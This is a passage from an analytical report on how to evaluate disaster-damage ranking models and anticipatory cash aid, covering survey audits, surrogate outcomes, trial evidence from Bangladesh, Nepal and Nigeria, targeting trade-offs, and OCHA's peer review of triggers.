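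Athey and colleagues make three assumptions. The first is that people who got the programme are comparable with those who did not, apart from differences the analyst has adjusted for. The second is that the link between early and late outcomes is the same in both data sets. The third, called surrogacy, is that once the analyst knows a person's early outcomes and background, knowing whether that person got the programme does not help predict the late outcome. Surrogacy fails if the programme affects the late outcome in a way that the early measurements miss.

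A surrogate therefore misleads when aid changes it without changing what it normally indicates. Athey and colleagues use the example of a clickbait advertisement, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in buying. Similarly, a food parcel can increase the number of meals a family eats in the week of the survey but leave the family as deep in debt as before. Strengthening a roof can keep a family out of debt without adding a meal. An index based only on meals would rank the parcels above the roofs, regardless of their lasting effects.

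The link can also reflect something nobody measured, a problem that *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) tries to address. Families with savings eat better after a storm and have healthier children later, so savings may explain part of the link between meals and health.

In a good test of the method, Athey and colleagues used a randomised job-training programme in California with nine years of follow-up data. They hid the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them with data from three other sites. With the first six quarters of results, the index predicted that the programme raised average employment by 6.1 percentage points, close to the true effect of 6.4, but with only one quarter it predicted 1.1.

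Companies often use a cruder version that *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls an autosurrogate. They estimate the long-term effect on an outcome from the short-term effect on the same outcome, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. In Riverside, the average effect over the first six quarters was 11.7 points. Using that figure unadjusted as the long-term estimate would have overstated the benefit by more than 80%.

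Results elsewhere are more mixed. *Estimating long term treatment effects* applied the index to nine long-running trials in development economics and found that it underestimated positive effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations. An error of the same size everywhere would not change a ranking of communities, but an average over nine trials can't show whether it would be the same in a port and a mountain village. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) is closer to the ranking problem because it used an index to decide whom a business should target. From the second month on, the estimated effects were indistinguishable from those based on the true later outcome.

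An agency that measures several early outcomes, including meals, debts and assets, could use the index to compare kinds of aid a few months after a storm. But it can't check whether the assumptions hold until someone has followed the same families for years.

### An audit of two communities

A survey of randomly chosen households avoids most of these assumptions, because it measures need directly. Suppose a model ranks Community E above Community F. Surveyors visit 100 random households in each and find 40% in need in E and 70% in F. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far it would typically vary from one sample to another, is

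√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100 + 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) = 0.067, or 6.7 points.

In practice, surveyors visit groups of neighbours to save travel, which makes the estimate less precise. If this clustering doubles the variance, the standard error rises to 9.5 points. The 30-point gap is still more than three times the standard error, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 49 points. The model put these two communities in the wrong order, at least by share of households in need.

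Detecting small gaps takes far larger surveys. With the same clustering, a survey would need about 380 households in each community for a 10-point gap between 50% and 60% to just reach the edge of the 95% interval, and about half of such surveys would still miss it. Audits are good at catching serious errors in a ranking, but they can't determine whether a community belongs in 50th or 51st place.

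### Combining a small survey with predictions

Interviewing 100 households in each of 200 communities would take 20,000 interviews. Prediction-powered inference makes a smaller survey go further by using it to correct a model's predictions. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that for an average it is the same calculation that survey statisticians have used since the 1970s:

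estimated need = (1/N) × Σ Ŷᵢ + (1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ).

Here Ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for household i, and Yᵢ is 1 if surveyors find the household in need and 0 if they do not. The first sum covers all N households and the second only the n surveyed ones. Suppose the model predicts need for 50% of a town's households on average. In a random sample of 100 households, it predicts 48%, but surveyors find 58% in need. The correction is 10 points, so the estimate for the town is 60%.

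The estimate is right on average even if the model is bad, as long as the surveyed households are a random sample. A good model makes the estimate more precise, because the standard error is roughly the standard deviation of the prediction errors divided by √n, where n is the number of surveyed households. With 100 households and a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 3 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for the survey alone. Matching that precision without the model would take a survey of about 270 households. A refined version of the method gives the predictions less weight when they are poor.

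The prediction errors must be measured on a real sample of the population in question. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) makes the same point about opinion research, where some researchers have tried replacing respondents with language models. If an agency drops the survey because the predictions look good, it will have no data to correct them with.

Many disaster models give every household in a community the same score. That score cancels out of the formula, so the community's estimate is just the survey average. Predictions can improve the estimate only if they vary between households, as they do in a building-by-building damage map. A model with one score per community can still help to estimate average need across a whole district.

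For a ranking, each community also needs its own correction. Mozer shows that one correction pooled across two groups cancels out when an analyst compares them. Suppose the model predicts 50% need in both E and F, but overstates need in E by 10 points and understates it in F by 20. A pooled correction adds the average, 5 points, to both predictions, so the communities would remain tied at 55% however many households the surveyors visited. Separate corrections give 40% for E and 70% for F.

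### Low-ranked places in the sample

The audit also has to include communities the model ranked low. As with inspections of satellite maps, auditors who visit only the top 50 can't find the places the model missed. Weighting the results afterwards can't fix this, because the other communities had no chance of being selected.

Suppose an agency helps 50 of 200 villages and surveys a random 20 of the other 150. If it finds that 2 of those 20 were badly hit, the best estimate is that the model missed 15 badly hit villages, but the 95% interval runs from 2 to about 48. Even if the survey found none, the model could still have missed about 20.

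Since most low-ranked places will turn out to be fine, agencies should check a smaller share of them and give each one checked more weight. In the pilot for *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026), a study of company filings, people checked 120 of the 223 passages that models had flagged, but only 59 of the 1,740 that no model had voted for. Each checked passage therefore represents about two passages in the first group and about 29 in the second. A single miss among the 59 would add about 29 to the estimated number of misses, so agencies should not make the sample of low-ranked places too small.

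That study also used its audited passages to refine its models' instructions and settings. This is a reasonable way to improve a model, but the same passages can no longer serve as an independent test. An agency that retrains its ranking model on an audit needs to test the new version on villages it left out of the retraining or on newly surveyed ones.

### When aid changes the outcome

Early aid can make a correct forecast look wrong. Suppose a model predicts that a typhoon will destroy 110 of the 1,000 houses in a municipality, above a 10% threshold for action. Carpenters strengthen roofs before landfall, which saves 20 houses, and officials record 90 destroyed houses, or 9%. An evaluator will count this as a false alarm, even though 110 houses would have been destroyed without the help, exactly as the model predicted. If the agency retrains the model on this record, the model will predict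 less damage there from similar storms and may leave the municipality out next time.

In November 2025 this effect was too small to distort the national count of houses, because the Philippine Red Cross strengthened only 176 roofs. It could matter in a single village, or if such programmes grow. Evacuation already has a much larger effect on deaths, so Fung-wong's death toll is weak evidence of whether a forecast of high deaths would have been right.

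Agencies should at least record what aid reached which households and when. They can then score the forecast on an outcome the aid could hardly have changed. Cash paid three days before landfall buys food and transport but saves few roofs, so the number of destroyed houses is still a fair test where families got cash. Where carpenters worked, evaluators can look at similar houses nearby that got no kit, as long as the carpenters didn't pick the weakest houses first.

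A related problem is selective labels, where a decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. A relief agency can see how a community fares without aid only if it sends none, and it often surveys only the communities where it worked. Its data then contain few examples of neglected communities that turned out to need help.

One solution is to compare communities just above the cut-off with those just below it. If the agency helps the top 50, communities ranked 41 to 50 should be similar to those ranked 51 to 60. Suppose a survey three months later finds that 30% of households are short of food in the communities that received aid and 42% in those that didn't. If the groups differ only in aid, then aid reduced the share of households short of food by about 12 percentage points. A full analysis, called a regression discontinuity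 design, also adjusts for the slight difference in the two groups' scores.

This comparison is convincing only if officials did not adjust scores to get a favoured community into the top 50, and if no other agency used the same list. With only ten communities on each side, one unusual town could also produce much of the gap. The result applies only near the cut-off, so it can help an agency decide whether to extend aid to the 51st community, but it does not show how much the top-ranked one gained. Randomised trials avoid some of these problems.

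The unaided communities also provide a cleaner test of the model, because early aid has not altered their damage. Need should fall steadily from the 51st community to the 200th. If surveyors find the 120th community as badly off as the 55th, the score isn't sorting them by need.

A trigger applies to a whole storm, so the equivalent test uses storms that fell just short of it. Kalmaegi triggered no early aid, so its housing damage is better suited than Fung-wong's to testing the 510 model. Evaluators should also save the model's forecasts for storms like Kalmaegi.

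### How slowly activations add up

Each activation of a trigger provides little more than one observation, however many municipalities it covers. The UN's trigger based on predicted house damage in the Philippines should release money about once every 3.4 years, so ten activations would take about 34 years.

If three of the ten were false alarms, the observed share would be 30%. Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples, gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 60%, so the same record would fit a trigger that is wrong one time in nine or three times in five. Roughly halving the width of the interval would take 40 activations, or 136 years, and the model will have been replaced by then.

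Storms that don't activate the trigger are far more common than storms that do, so an agency that keeps data only on activations loses most of its evidence. It can't use the storms without activations to estimate how often an activation is a false alarm, but it can use them to check whether the trigger misses destructive storms and whether the model ranks municipalities correctly.

### Borrowing evidence from other countries and older storms

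Pooling across countries is the quickest way to get more activations. Ten countries with similar triggers would together have ten activations in about 3.4 years. The pooled figure describes each country only if the triggers are about equally reliable. If five countries have a true false-alarm share of 10% and the other five 50%, the average of 30% is wrong for all of them. A better method is partial pooling, which sets each country's estimate between its own record and the average, and gives more weight to the country's record as it grows. A cyclone that crosses three countries should also not count as three independent tests.

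Precision also depends on how many places are hit. Suppose a model flags 75% of badly hit villages and 12.5% of the rest. If a storm badly hits 40 of 200 villages, the model's precision is 60%. If a milder storm badly hits only 10, its precision falls to 24%, though the model is no worse at distinguishing badly hit villages from the rest. Prati and de Faria therefore monitor recall and specificity (one minus the false alarm rate), which don't depend on how many places are hit. These are safer to pool than precision, provided that the model detects damage equally well in mild and severe storms.

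Models that run on global data, like the grid version that Kooshki Forooshani and colleagues tested, make pooling easier. But using the same inputs does not make the damage records comparable, because one country may call a house destroyed when another would call it damaged.

Agencies can also replay old forecasts to see what a trigger would have done, as *Evaluating impact-based forecasting models for tropical cyclone anticipatory action* did for Typhoon Kammuri. This lets them test a trigger on decades of storms in a few weeks. But forecasts have improved, so a trigger tested on forecasts from 2005 may look worse than it would with today's. A threshold chosen because it worked on the same storms will also look better than it is. Walk-forward validation, which tests a model on each period using only data from earlier ones, helps with this second problem, although for cyclones it left few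 severe cases to learn from in the early years.

Replays are also reliable only if the same wind still does the same damage. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested whether monitoring software can detect this kind of change without outcome data, using about 590,000 payment transactions and artificial changes. The software detected every shift in the inputs but missed every case in which the inputs looked normal and only their link to fraud had changed. An earthquake that weakens houses before a typhoon could cause the same failure, because the wind forecast and the census table would still look normal.

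The easiest assumption to overlook is that the replay uses only data that existed at the time. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, re-examined an AI system that appeared to forecast US Covid-19 hospital admissions 11% better than the official combined forecast. The system had used corrected records, while the official forecasters had only the early ones. The two performed equally well where later corrections changed the latest figure by at most 1%, but the AI system looked 31% better where corrections changed it by more than a quarter. Bracher and Funk attribute virtually the whole gain to the corrected data, and this pattern strongly supports their conclusion.

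A disaster replay can go wrong if it uses a poverty map updated after the storm or a count of past disasters that includes late reports. The evaluator needs dated versions of both the inputs and the outcomes. The evaluator should also score the original prediction, as in *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026), where later labels can update a model but not the prediction it has already made.

Forecasting in real time removes the problem. In the official contest for the 2025–26 season, a revised version of the Covid-19 system made its forecasts before the outcomes occurred and came first for all three diseases. Relief agencies could do the same at little cost by filing a dated ranking before every storm, whether or not they use it to release money.

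## Whether aid sent early improved people's lives

Comparing a ranking filed before a storm with later damage records can show whether the forecast was right, but not whether the aid sent because of it helped anyone. A model may correctly predict which villages a river will flood, and cash may reach every family there the day before, but if the shops have already closed, those families may eat no better than they would have without the cash.

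Agencies mostly report outputs, such as speed and the number of people reached. For example, WFP quickly paid 210,000 people before Typhoon Fung-wong. This shows that its payment system works, but the figures would be the same if the money had gone to homes the storm never touched.

A randomised trial measures the benefit directly. Researchers draw lots to decide which villages or households get the aid, so the groups with and without aid are alike on average in poverty, housing and exposure to floods. If their lives then differ by more than chance would explain, the aid is the likely cause.

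### Cash against no cash

In July 2020, a forecast of high water on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh led the World Food Programme to send 4,500 taka, about two weeks of food spending, to each of 23,434 very poor households. On average, the money came a week before the water peaked locally. In *The Importance of Being Early?*, Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) compared recipients with similar households that got nothing.

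Researchers could not assign aid by lottery in an emergency, so they compared households that WFP could pay with households that it could not. WFP had hired only one mobile-money company, bKash, so households on the same aid lists without a working bKash account received no transfer. Interviewers phoned 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment and 2,235 that it had excluded, 10 to 12 weeks after the transfer.

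Children had eaten at least three meals the day before in 80% of the excluded households. The share was 4 percentage points higher among selected households, a gap that would arise by chance about once in 500 times. Life satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 2.4 in selected households and 2.0 in excluded ones, a difference of 0.18 standard deviations. Selected households were also more likely to have moved their livestock to safety (about 21% against 17%), and they lost slightly fewer animals and crops. Adults' diets and borrowing did not clearly differ.

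The largest effect was on hunger during the flood. An adult had gone a whole day without eating in 29% of households excluded from the aid, and the share was 18 percentage points lower among households selected for it. These figures come from a smaller survey five months later and rely on people's memories, though few people forget going that long without food.

If these estimates hold for all 23,434 households, the cash kept about 4,200 of them from going a day without food and, some ten weeks later, allowed children in roughly 800 more households to eat three meals on a given day. These effects can't be calculated from the number of households reached or from the money arriving about 100 days sooner than after the 2019 flood.

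The main doubt is whether the two groups were alike. The selected households had slightly more schooling, and 14% of them had received hygiene kits from another UN agency, compared with 7% of the others. Nobody had surveyed either group before the flood. When Pople and colleagues looked only at people with no schooling, the gains in welfare were about the same size, but the results on preparation and lost assets were no longer statistically significant. The findings on meals and life satisfaction are therefore more secure than those on assets. But the gap in life satisfaction may be larger than the benefit of the aid, if people without the money felt worse because their neighbours got it.

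By the five-month survey, the gaps in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared. The gap in adults' diets had grown from 0.04 standard deviations to 0.36, which is strange for a single payment worth two weeks of food. Part of the increase may be chance, since the later survey was much smaller.

The study gives good evidence that cash helped very poor families through a severe flood. But it can't show whether the same cash would have helped less a month later, which an agency needs to know before it commits money based on a forecast.

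### The same cash, sooner or later

*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) compared earlier and later aid by randomising when it reached 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh. Within each country, the World Food Programme gave every participating household the same amount and varied only the date.

For the October 2022 river flood in Nepal, the payment was $115. Payments to the early villages began two days after the water peaked, and the other villages waited about six weeks. For the July 2024 flood in Bangladesh, the payment was $41. One group of villages received it two days before the peak, a second group one month after the peak, and a third group two months after.

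Interviewers visited three times. On the first visit, only the early villages had received money. The second visit came a few weeks after the next payment, and the third came three months after the flood in Bangladesh and nearly eight months after it in Nepal. The table shows how far the early villages were ahead of those paid a month or six weeks after the flood, with both countries combined. The 95% intervals in brackets come from the published standard errors.

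| Outcome | First visit | Second visit | Third visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food consumption score (average about 48) | +1.1 (−0.0 to 2.3) | +0.9 (−0.4 to 2.2) | +0.4 (−0.5 to 1.4) |
| Households with an acceptable diet, percentage points | +4.2 (1.5 to 6.9) | +0.5 (−2.4 to 3.4) | +0.2 (−1.8 to 2.2) |
| Anxiety and depression, standard deviations | −0.10 (−0.19 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.09) | 0.00 (−0.07 to 0.06) |
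| Life satisfaction, standard deviations | +0.18 (0.08 to 0.28) | +0.01 (−0.07 to 0.08) | +0.02 (−0.04 to 0.08) |

Christian and colleagues call this a pure gain. The early villages did better for some weeks and were no worse off later, so their welfare over the whole period was higher. About four more households in every hundred had an acceptable diet for a month or so. Early households in Bangladesh also borrowed $9 less while the others waited.

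The benefit of the early cash to food scores had lasted about six weeks by the second visit, when the Bangladeshi villages still waiting for money scored 2.2 points below the early villages. The tie between the two paid groups on food is therefore not explained by the early cash having stopped working and the later cash never having worked. But neither paid group was measurably more satisfied with life than the waiting villages by then, so the early gain in life satisfaction had faded by itself.

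In Nepal, the early households received their money soon after the peak, over 90% of them within two weeks. An agency with good payment lists might manage that without any forecast, so the Nepalese half of the trial is evidence more for fast relief than for acting on predictions.

### Livestock and tools in Nigeria

A trial in Adamawa, in northeast Nigeria, tested a much larger payment. The International Rescue Committee gave about $400 to each of 1,450 households, as it reports in *Acting Before Disaster Strikes* (2023). Half of the households, chosen at random, got the money in late July 2022, when river forecasts crossed a threshold, and the other half got it on 7 November, after the flood.

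In December, 57% of the households that received aid early had invested in productive assets such as livestock and farm tools, compared with 44% of those that received it later (International Rescue Committee, 2023). If all 725 households in each group answered, the 95% interval for that 13-point gap is roughly 8 to 18 points. The households that received aid early also took more precautions, such as harvesting early and stockpiling food. *Anticipatory cash transfers for climate resilience* (Balana, Adeyanju and colleagues) found no significant difference in spending on food or other goods.

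The gap in investment is hard to interpret because the later payment came about two months behind schedule, a delay acknowledged in the International Rescue Committee's *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners*. The early households had more than four months to buy a goat before the survey, and the others had about five weeks. Some of the later households may not have bought one yet. Another survey the following spring would have helped to settle this.

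The results on hunger are also less clear than the charity's publicity suggests. In its press release, the charity described the early households as less hungry, but in its research brief it reported no significant effect on short-term food security. According to the brief, early recipients were less likely to cut meals or sell livestock. Yet by its index of coping strategies, 64% of the later households were food secure in December, compared with 59% of the early ones.

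Both groups were far better off than in the spring. The share with acceptable diets rose from just over a third to 94%. The trial had no group without cash, because the charity thought it unethical to withhold money from families who were already eligible. Nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the payments and how much from the change of season.

### Why some gains last and others fade

In *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?*, Humphrey and Kurtz (2026) reviewed these trials and several others for the charity Mercy Corps. They conclude that in Nepal and Bangladesh, early aid mostly brought the same benefits sooner. In Nigeria and Mongolia, they argue, it helped people protect their livelihoods in ways that later aid could not. Mongolian herders who received $236 before an extreme winter ate little better on average, but the poorer ones avoided large losses of livestock.

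Studies suggest that early aid protects livelihoods when the threat is severe, the payment is large, and people have time to use it well. The best evidence concerns how the money is paid. In a trial in Somalia before a drought, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization gave some households $210 at once and others $70 a month for three months. Both payment schedules improved food security, but only the single payment reduced livestock losses in the short term. Both groups received the same total and faced the same drought, so the difference in livestock losses probably came from how the money was paid.

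The argument about severity is weaker. Humphrey and Kurtz describe the floods in Nepal and Bangladesh as relatively moderate, but Christian and colleagues call both severe, and 79% of the Nepalese households they surveyed reported damage to their farms. Payment size more plausibly explains the difference between Nepal and Nigeria, although the review understates the contrast it needs to explain. At one point it puts typical transfers in Bangladesh and Nepal at $40 to $60, but Nepalese households got $115. With so few countries, each with its own hazard, payment and survey dates, nobody can separate these causes with confidence.

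Humphrey and Kurtz also write that "every day of earlier action makes a difference" when the aim is to prevent short-term harm. The Jamuna study offers only weak support for this. Each additional day that aid arrived before the local flood peak was associated with increases of 0.015 standard deviations in the measure of children's meals and 0.011 in life satisfaction, but neither result remained statistically significant after correcting for testing eight outcomes. An earlier version of the study, *The importance of being early*, presented the benefit of acting one day earlier as a finding, but the 2026 version calls it exploratory.

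The benefits of early aid also faded in droughts. *The Earlier the Better?* (Pople, Premand and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Niger in which large payments before the lean season improved welfare more than the usual response did, both before and during that season. The differences did not last beyond the lean season, and the early payments had no visible effect on livelihoods. Concern Worldwide's *Evidence from a cash transfer project in Niger* found that starting cash payments two months earlier temporarily improved food security but apparently did not reduce malnutrition among young children. This is a reason not to use food security as a surrogate outcome for child health.

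### What early aid costs when the forecast is wrong

Christian and colleagues' "pure gain" depends on early and late payments going to the same people. In their trial they did, because WFP chose all the recipients before the flood. In ordinary relief, an agency that waits can see who was flooded and pay only them. Christian and colleagues point out that their experiment doesn't measure this advantage.

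A simple calculation shows how much it could matter. Let p be the share of early recipients whom the flood really hits. Early cash is then better, on average, if

p × (benefit of early cash to a flooded household) + (1 − p) × (benefit to a dry one) > benefit of later cash to a flooded household.

Suppose the three benefits are 10, 4 and 9 units. Early cash is then better only if p is above 83%. The smaller the advantage of speed, the more accurate the forecast has to be, and the trials suggest the advantage is real but modest.

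Whether real programmes pass such a test depends on what counts as a hit. On the Jamuna in 2020, 87% of the excluded households had water at or above floor level. In Bangladesh in 2024, 88% of the surveyed households said the flood had harmed their health, 43% said it had damaged their farms, and 39% had water in the house. An agency concerned with health could call the 2024 forecast excellent, while one concerned with housing could call it poor.

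The calculation also overstates the advantage of late aid. It assumes that an agency can find the flooded households afterwards, but some villages never report. Pople and colleagues also defend early payments on the grounds that cash sent to a poor family that stays dry still buys food, which is a fair point if most people on the lists are poor.

### The poorest and those who gain most

None of these trials tested whether ranking communities differently would have done more good. In each, WFP or the charity had already chosen the area and drawn up the list, and the researchers varied only whether or when the money arrived. The most thorough study of how the choice of recipients affects the benefit covers ordinary poverty aid in Kenya, not disaster aid.

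In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) asked whether the poorest households also gain most from cash. The charity GiveDirectly had made one-off transfers in a trial that randomised who got the money and when. According to *Targeting impact versus deprivation*, a project summary from Sweden's research-computing service, NAISS, the transfers were about $1,000 and the trial covered 653 villages. The analysis covers 4,749 eligible households.

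The team used basic facts about each household, such as its size and the age of its head, to predict its average consumption over the follow-up period without the transfer, and how much the transfer would add. They estimated the gains with a generalised random forest, which combines many decision trees that each split households into groups whose gains differ as much as possible. They could then compare the poorer half of the sample with the half that would gain most. The two halves overlap because some poor households also gain a lot.

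The working-paper version, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), gives the detailed figures. Without aid, the poorest half would consume 45% less per person than the half that gains most, but the transfer raised consumption 64% more in the half that gains most than in the poorest half. Larger households, and those with middle-aged heads, tended to gain more. The young and the old were more likely to be among the poorest. Households that gained a lot were more likely to have applied for a loan in the past year, which suggests that they had plans for the money but couldn't borrow it.

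Which half should get priority depends on the moral weights. Suppose a typical household in the poorer half consumes 55 units and gains 10, and one in the richer half consumes 100 and gains 16.4. If a unit counts the same for everyone, the richer household gets priority. The poorer household gets priority once inequality aversion (e) exceeds about 0.8, so it is slightly ahead under the log rule, where e is 1.

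That calculation treats each half as one average household. Haushofer and colleagues instead searched for the best set of individual households, choosing whom to treat so as to maximise

the sum of W(consumption without aid + gain from aid) over all households and periods.

Here W converts consumption into welfare, and the gain is zero for a household that gets no transfer. The paper uses a form of W in which each dollar a household already has reduces the value of an extra dollar by a fixed percentage, and it varies that percentage over a range that includes preferences about as egalitarian as the log rule. Across the range, the best set of recipients included at least as many of the households that gain most as of the poorest households. The published version concludes that ranking by poverty alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

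This is strong evidence against ranking by poverty alone, but it doesn't justify ranking by gain alone, because the best set of recipients usually includes some of the poorest and some of those who would gain most. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that one programme might give cash to those who gain most from it while another removes whatever keeps the poorest from benefiting. They also cite a study of a cash programme in Niger that found no trade-off between reaching the poorest and reaching those who gain most.

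One exception, which matters more for relief than for poverty aid, is that poorer households seemed to gain more on an index of food security. Haushofer and colleagues discount this result because the index appears to measure food per person, and every household got the same sum, so larger households gained less per person. When they looked at total food consumption, they found the trade-off again. But a relief agency that wants to reduce the number of hungry people may care about food per person, so this exception could be the main result for that agency.

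The Kenyan transfers were also large enough to start a business, and they arrived in ordinary times. Families who receive $41 during a flood mostly spend it on food, and the hungriest may well gain most from it. The study is still a good reason to measure benefit separately from need after a disaster, but its results do not reliably predict what those measurements will show.

The study's warning about methods still applies to disaster aid. An ordinary regression picked households that were somewhat poorer and gained substantially less, mainly because it greatly overestimated their gains. A relief agency using the same tool could wrongly conclude that the worst-off places benefit most.

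### A trial that compares rankings

A relief agency could measure the benefit of its aid by drawing lots among communities near the cut-off in its ranking. An agency that can help 50 of 200 communities, for example, could help the top 40 as usual and draw lots for the last ten places among those ranked 41 to 60. Three months later, surveyors would visit all 20 and compare the ten that received aid with the ten that did not. The difference estimates the benefit of aid for communities near the cut-off. This avoids the ethical problem in Nigeria, because the budget would have left out ten of the 20 anyway.

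One storm would not provide enough communities for the trial. If surveyors interview 40 households in each community, and 5% of the variation in the outcome lies between communities, the trial would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a benefit only if it were at least about 0.34 standard deviations. The gains in life satisfaction in the flood trials were about half that. Detecting a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations with the same probability would take about 100 communities, or five storms with the same lottery.

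To find out whether it should have used another ranking, the agency has to compare two rules, which a lottery near the cut-off doesn't do. Suppose the agency can help 50 communities, and one rule ranks communities by predicted damage while the other also counts poverty. If 35 communities are in the top 50 under both rules, they get aid either way and don't affect the comparison. That leaves 15 places, with 15 communities that only the damage rule would help and 15 that only the poverty rule would help. The agency can pair each community on one list with one on the other and flip a coin to decide which of the two gets aid.

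| Communities chosen only by | Short of food with aid | Short of food without aid | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage rule | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| Poverty rule | 30% | 42% | 12 points |

Aid did more than twice as much good in the communities that the poverty rule would add. An evaluator who looked only at the communities that got aid would still prefer the damage rule, because fewer people are short of food in the communities it selects. If the communities that the poverty rule would add are also worse off, moral weights that favour the poor strengthen the case for that rule. If the weights favour one rule and the benefits favour the other, the agency has to apply weights it chose beforehand.

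The agency should also put the rules on record before the trial. Otherwise, it could try a dozen and announce whichever happened to win. There is a precedent in the Kenyan project, where Haushofer, Miguel and colleagues (2017, *GE Effects of Cash Transfers*) filed a plan for testing candidate targeting rules years before they published the results.

The drawback is the number of communities required. With the same number of communities, the standard error is twice as large when comparing two benefits as when measuring one. Detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between two benefits would therefore take around 400 communities, compared with 100 for detecting a single benefit of that size. A single agency is unlikely to reach 400 in one season, but several could pool their lotteries if they ask the same survey questions at the same interval after each storm.

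In the meantime, analysts could reuse existing trials. At the time of the first survey visit in Bangladesh in 2024, 100 randomly chosen villages had received cash and 200 had not. An analyst could rank all 300 by the damage a model would have predicted from the forecasts available at the time, then measure the benefit of cash separately in the top and bottom halves. If cash did no more good in the top half, predicted damage would be a doubtful guide to where this kind of aid should go. The test would need no new survey or flood, but it would cover only poor, flood-prone districts that WFP had already picked, and it might be too small to detect a modest difference.

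## Who reviews the models and what can stop their use

If a new analysis of the Bangladesh trial showed that predicted damage was a poor guide to where cash helps, someone would have to change the ranking or stop using it. Outside experts review some of these models for the UN, but they can only advise. The funds that pay for the aid and the agencies that deliver it hold most of the power to stop a model's use.

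### OCHA's peer review

OCHA runs the main system of outside review. It began with a draft, the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *A Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics in Humanitarian Response* (2019). An organisation that builds or uses a model asks the Centre for a review, and a moderator on the Centre's staff picks reviewers from a pool of outside experts. The reviewers are unpaid and may not review their own organisation's models.

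Under Poirier's *A framework for the responsible use of predictive analytics*, reviewers evaluate technical rigour, operational readiness and ethics. The organisation first submits a model card, a short account of the model's purpose, data and limits. A technical reviewer examines the data, methods and accuracy. The organisation also writes an implementation plan, which sets out what agencies will do with the predictions. Operational readiness depends on whether the predictions arrive in time and in a usable form, and whether anyone has the money and local staff to act on them.

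An ethical reviewer then fills in a matrix with a row for each group that has a stake in the model, such as affected people, donors and the host government. The columns list possible failures, including false alarms, missed disasters and bias. The reviewer marks how serious each failure would be for each group. For example, a missed typhoon may be unacceptable to the people in its path, while a donor may worry more about a false alarm. The reviewer also recommends ways to reduce the worst risks. The 2019 draft also includes the question of how a model could "perpetuate and encode past mistake", which is important for a ranking trained on incomplete records. The Centre collects the findings in a final report.

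### The review of the typhoon model

No trigger in an OCHA plan had gone through this process before the 510 typhoon model. The Centre for Humanitarian Data chose two doctoral researchers, Daniela Gawehns of Leiden University for the technical review and Anulekha Nandi of the London School of Economics for the ethical one. The work lasted from September 2021 to July 2022, although the 2019 draft had estimated one or two months.

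OCHA's plan for the Philippines was approved in the month the review began, so for most of a year up to $7.5 million depended on a model still under review. The plan's trigger was a forecast of severe damage to at least 5,000 homes. Typhoon Rai damaged 1.9 million homes across the country in December 2021, but it never met the trigger because it strengthened so quickly that the forecasts showed the scale of the damage too late.

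The final report, which Netherlands Red Cross 510 received in August 2022, recommends keeping better records of the model. Each version should have a numbered release and a list of its input data, so that others can reproduce an old forecast. The developers should also publish the missing scores for Typhoon Surigae and explain why they measured error as they did.

The reviewers' harder request was to specify how much the model's performance may vary between typhoons. The model could beat a simpler method on average and still fail badly in one storm, so an agency needs to know how large a failure it will accept. The reviewers also wanted the plan to explain how much the decision depended on the model and what staff would do if it missed a storm. In 2019, Typhoon Phanfone reached the trigger only 12 hours before landfall, too late for any early aid.

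These requests were sensible but left out a major source of error. The published findings don't discuss municipalities with incomplete damage counts, and the reviewers did not ask for field checks in places the model ranked low.

Later plans included some of the requested changes. The Red Cross's 2024 protocol lists each combination of probability and number of destroyed houses that releases money, as the technical review had recommended. The Red Cross and OCHA also added wind triggers, partly to catch storms that strengthen late. According to IFRC, the Philippine Red Cross can consider other funds if a warning comes too late or the storm hits an area the protocol doesn't cover.

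This solves only part of the problem, because the Red Cross's wind trigger still requires three days' notice, which is more than a storm like Kalmaegi gives. The protocol's public summary also doesn't name the version of the 510 model the protocol uses or set an error level that would rule the model out.

### Two drought triggers

Reviewers of a drought trigger in Burkina Faso asked more directly who would get the aid. The trigger releases $15 million when a seasonal forecast shows a high enough chance of low rainfall over enough of the target area. According to OCHA's *Drought Anticipatory Action Trigger in Burkina Faso* (2022), the ethical reviewer asked why the plan left out Est, a region at high risk of food insecurity, and whether the money might do more good elsewhere. The reviewer also asked why rainfall alone should release the money when conflict and food prices also cause hunger.

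The plan barely mentioned affected communities and did not explain how an outsider could find out why the trigger had fired. It also gave nobody the power to halt a release, although an earlier evaluation in Ethiopia had recommended that someone be able to do so.

In Niger, the technical reviewer found a low or negative correlation between the forecasts and observed rainfall in the north. Where the correlation was negative, forecasts of dry weather tended to precede wetter seasons. *Anticipatory Action Trigger for Drought in Niger* (2023) treats a false alarm as less serious than a missed drought, because the planned aid should still be useful in a normal year. It also recommends checking whether gaps in climate data could make the allocation between regions unfair. This check is closer to a test of completeness by area than anything in the typhoon review, though it covers rainfall data rather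 than reports of need.

Each review had one technical and one ethical reviewer, so what it examined probably depended heavily on who they were. The question about Est would have been just as useful in the Philippines, where OCHA's plan covers three of 18 regions.

OCHA's Centre designed the Burkina Faso trigger and also organised its review. The outside experts still criticised it freely. But under the 2019 draft, the Centre's moderator chooses the reviewers and prepares the final report. Someone outside the Centre should do both when the Centre built the model.

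### Advice that agencies can ignore

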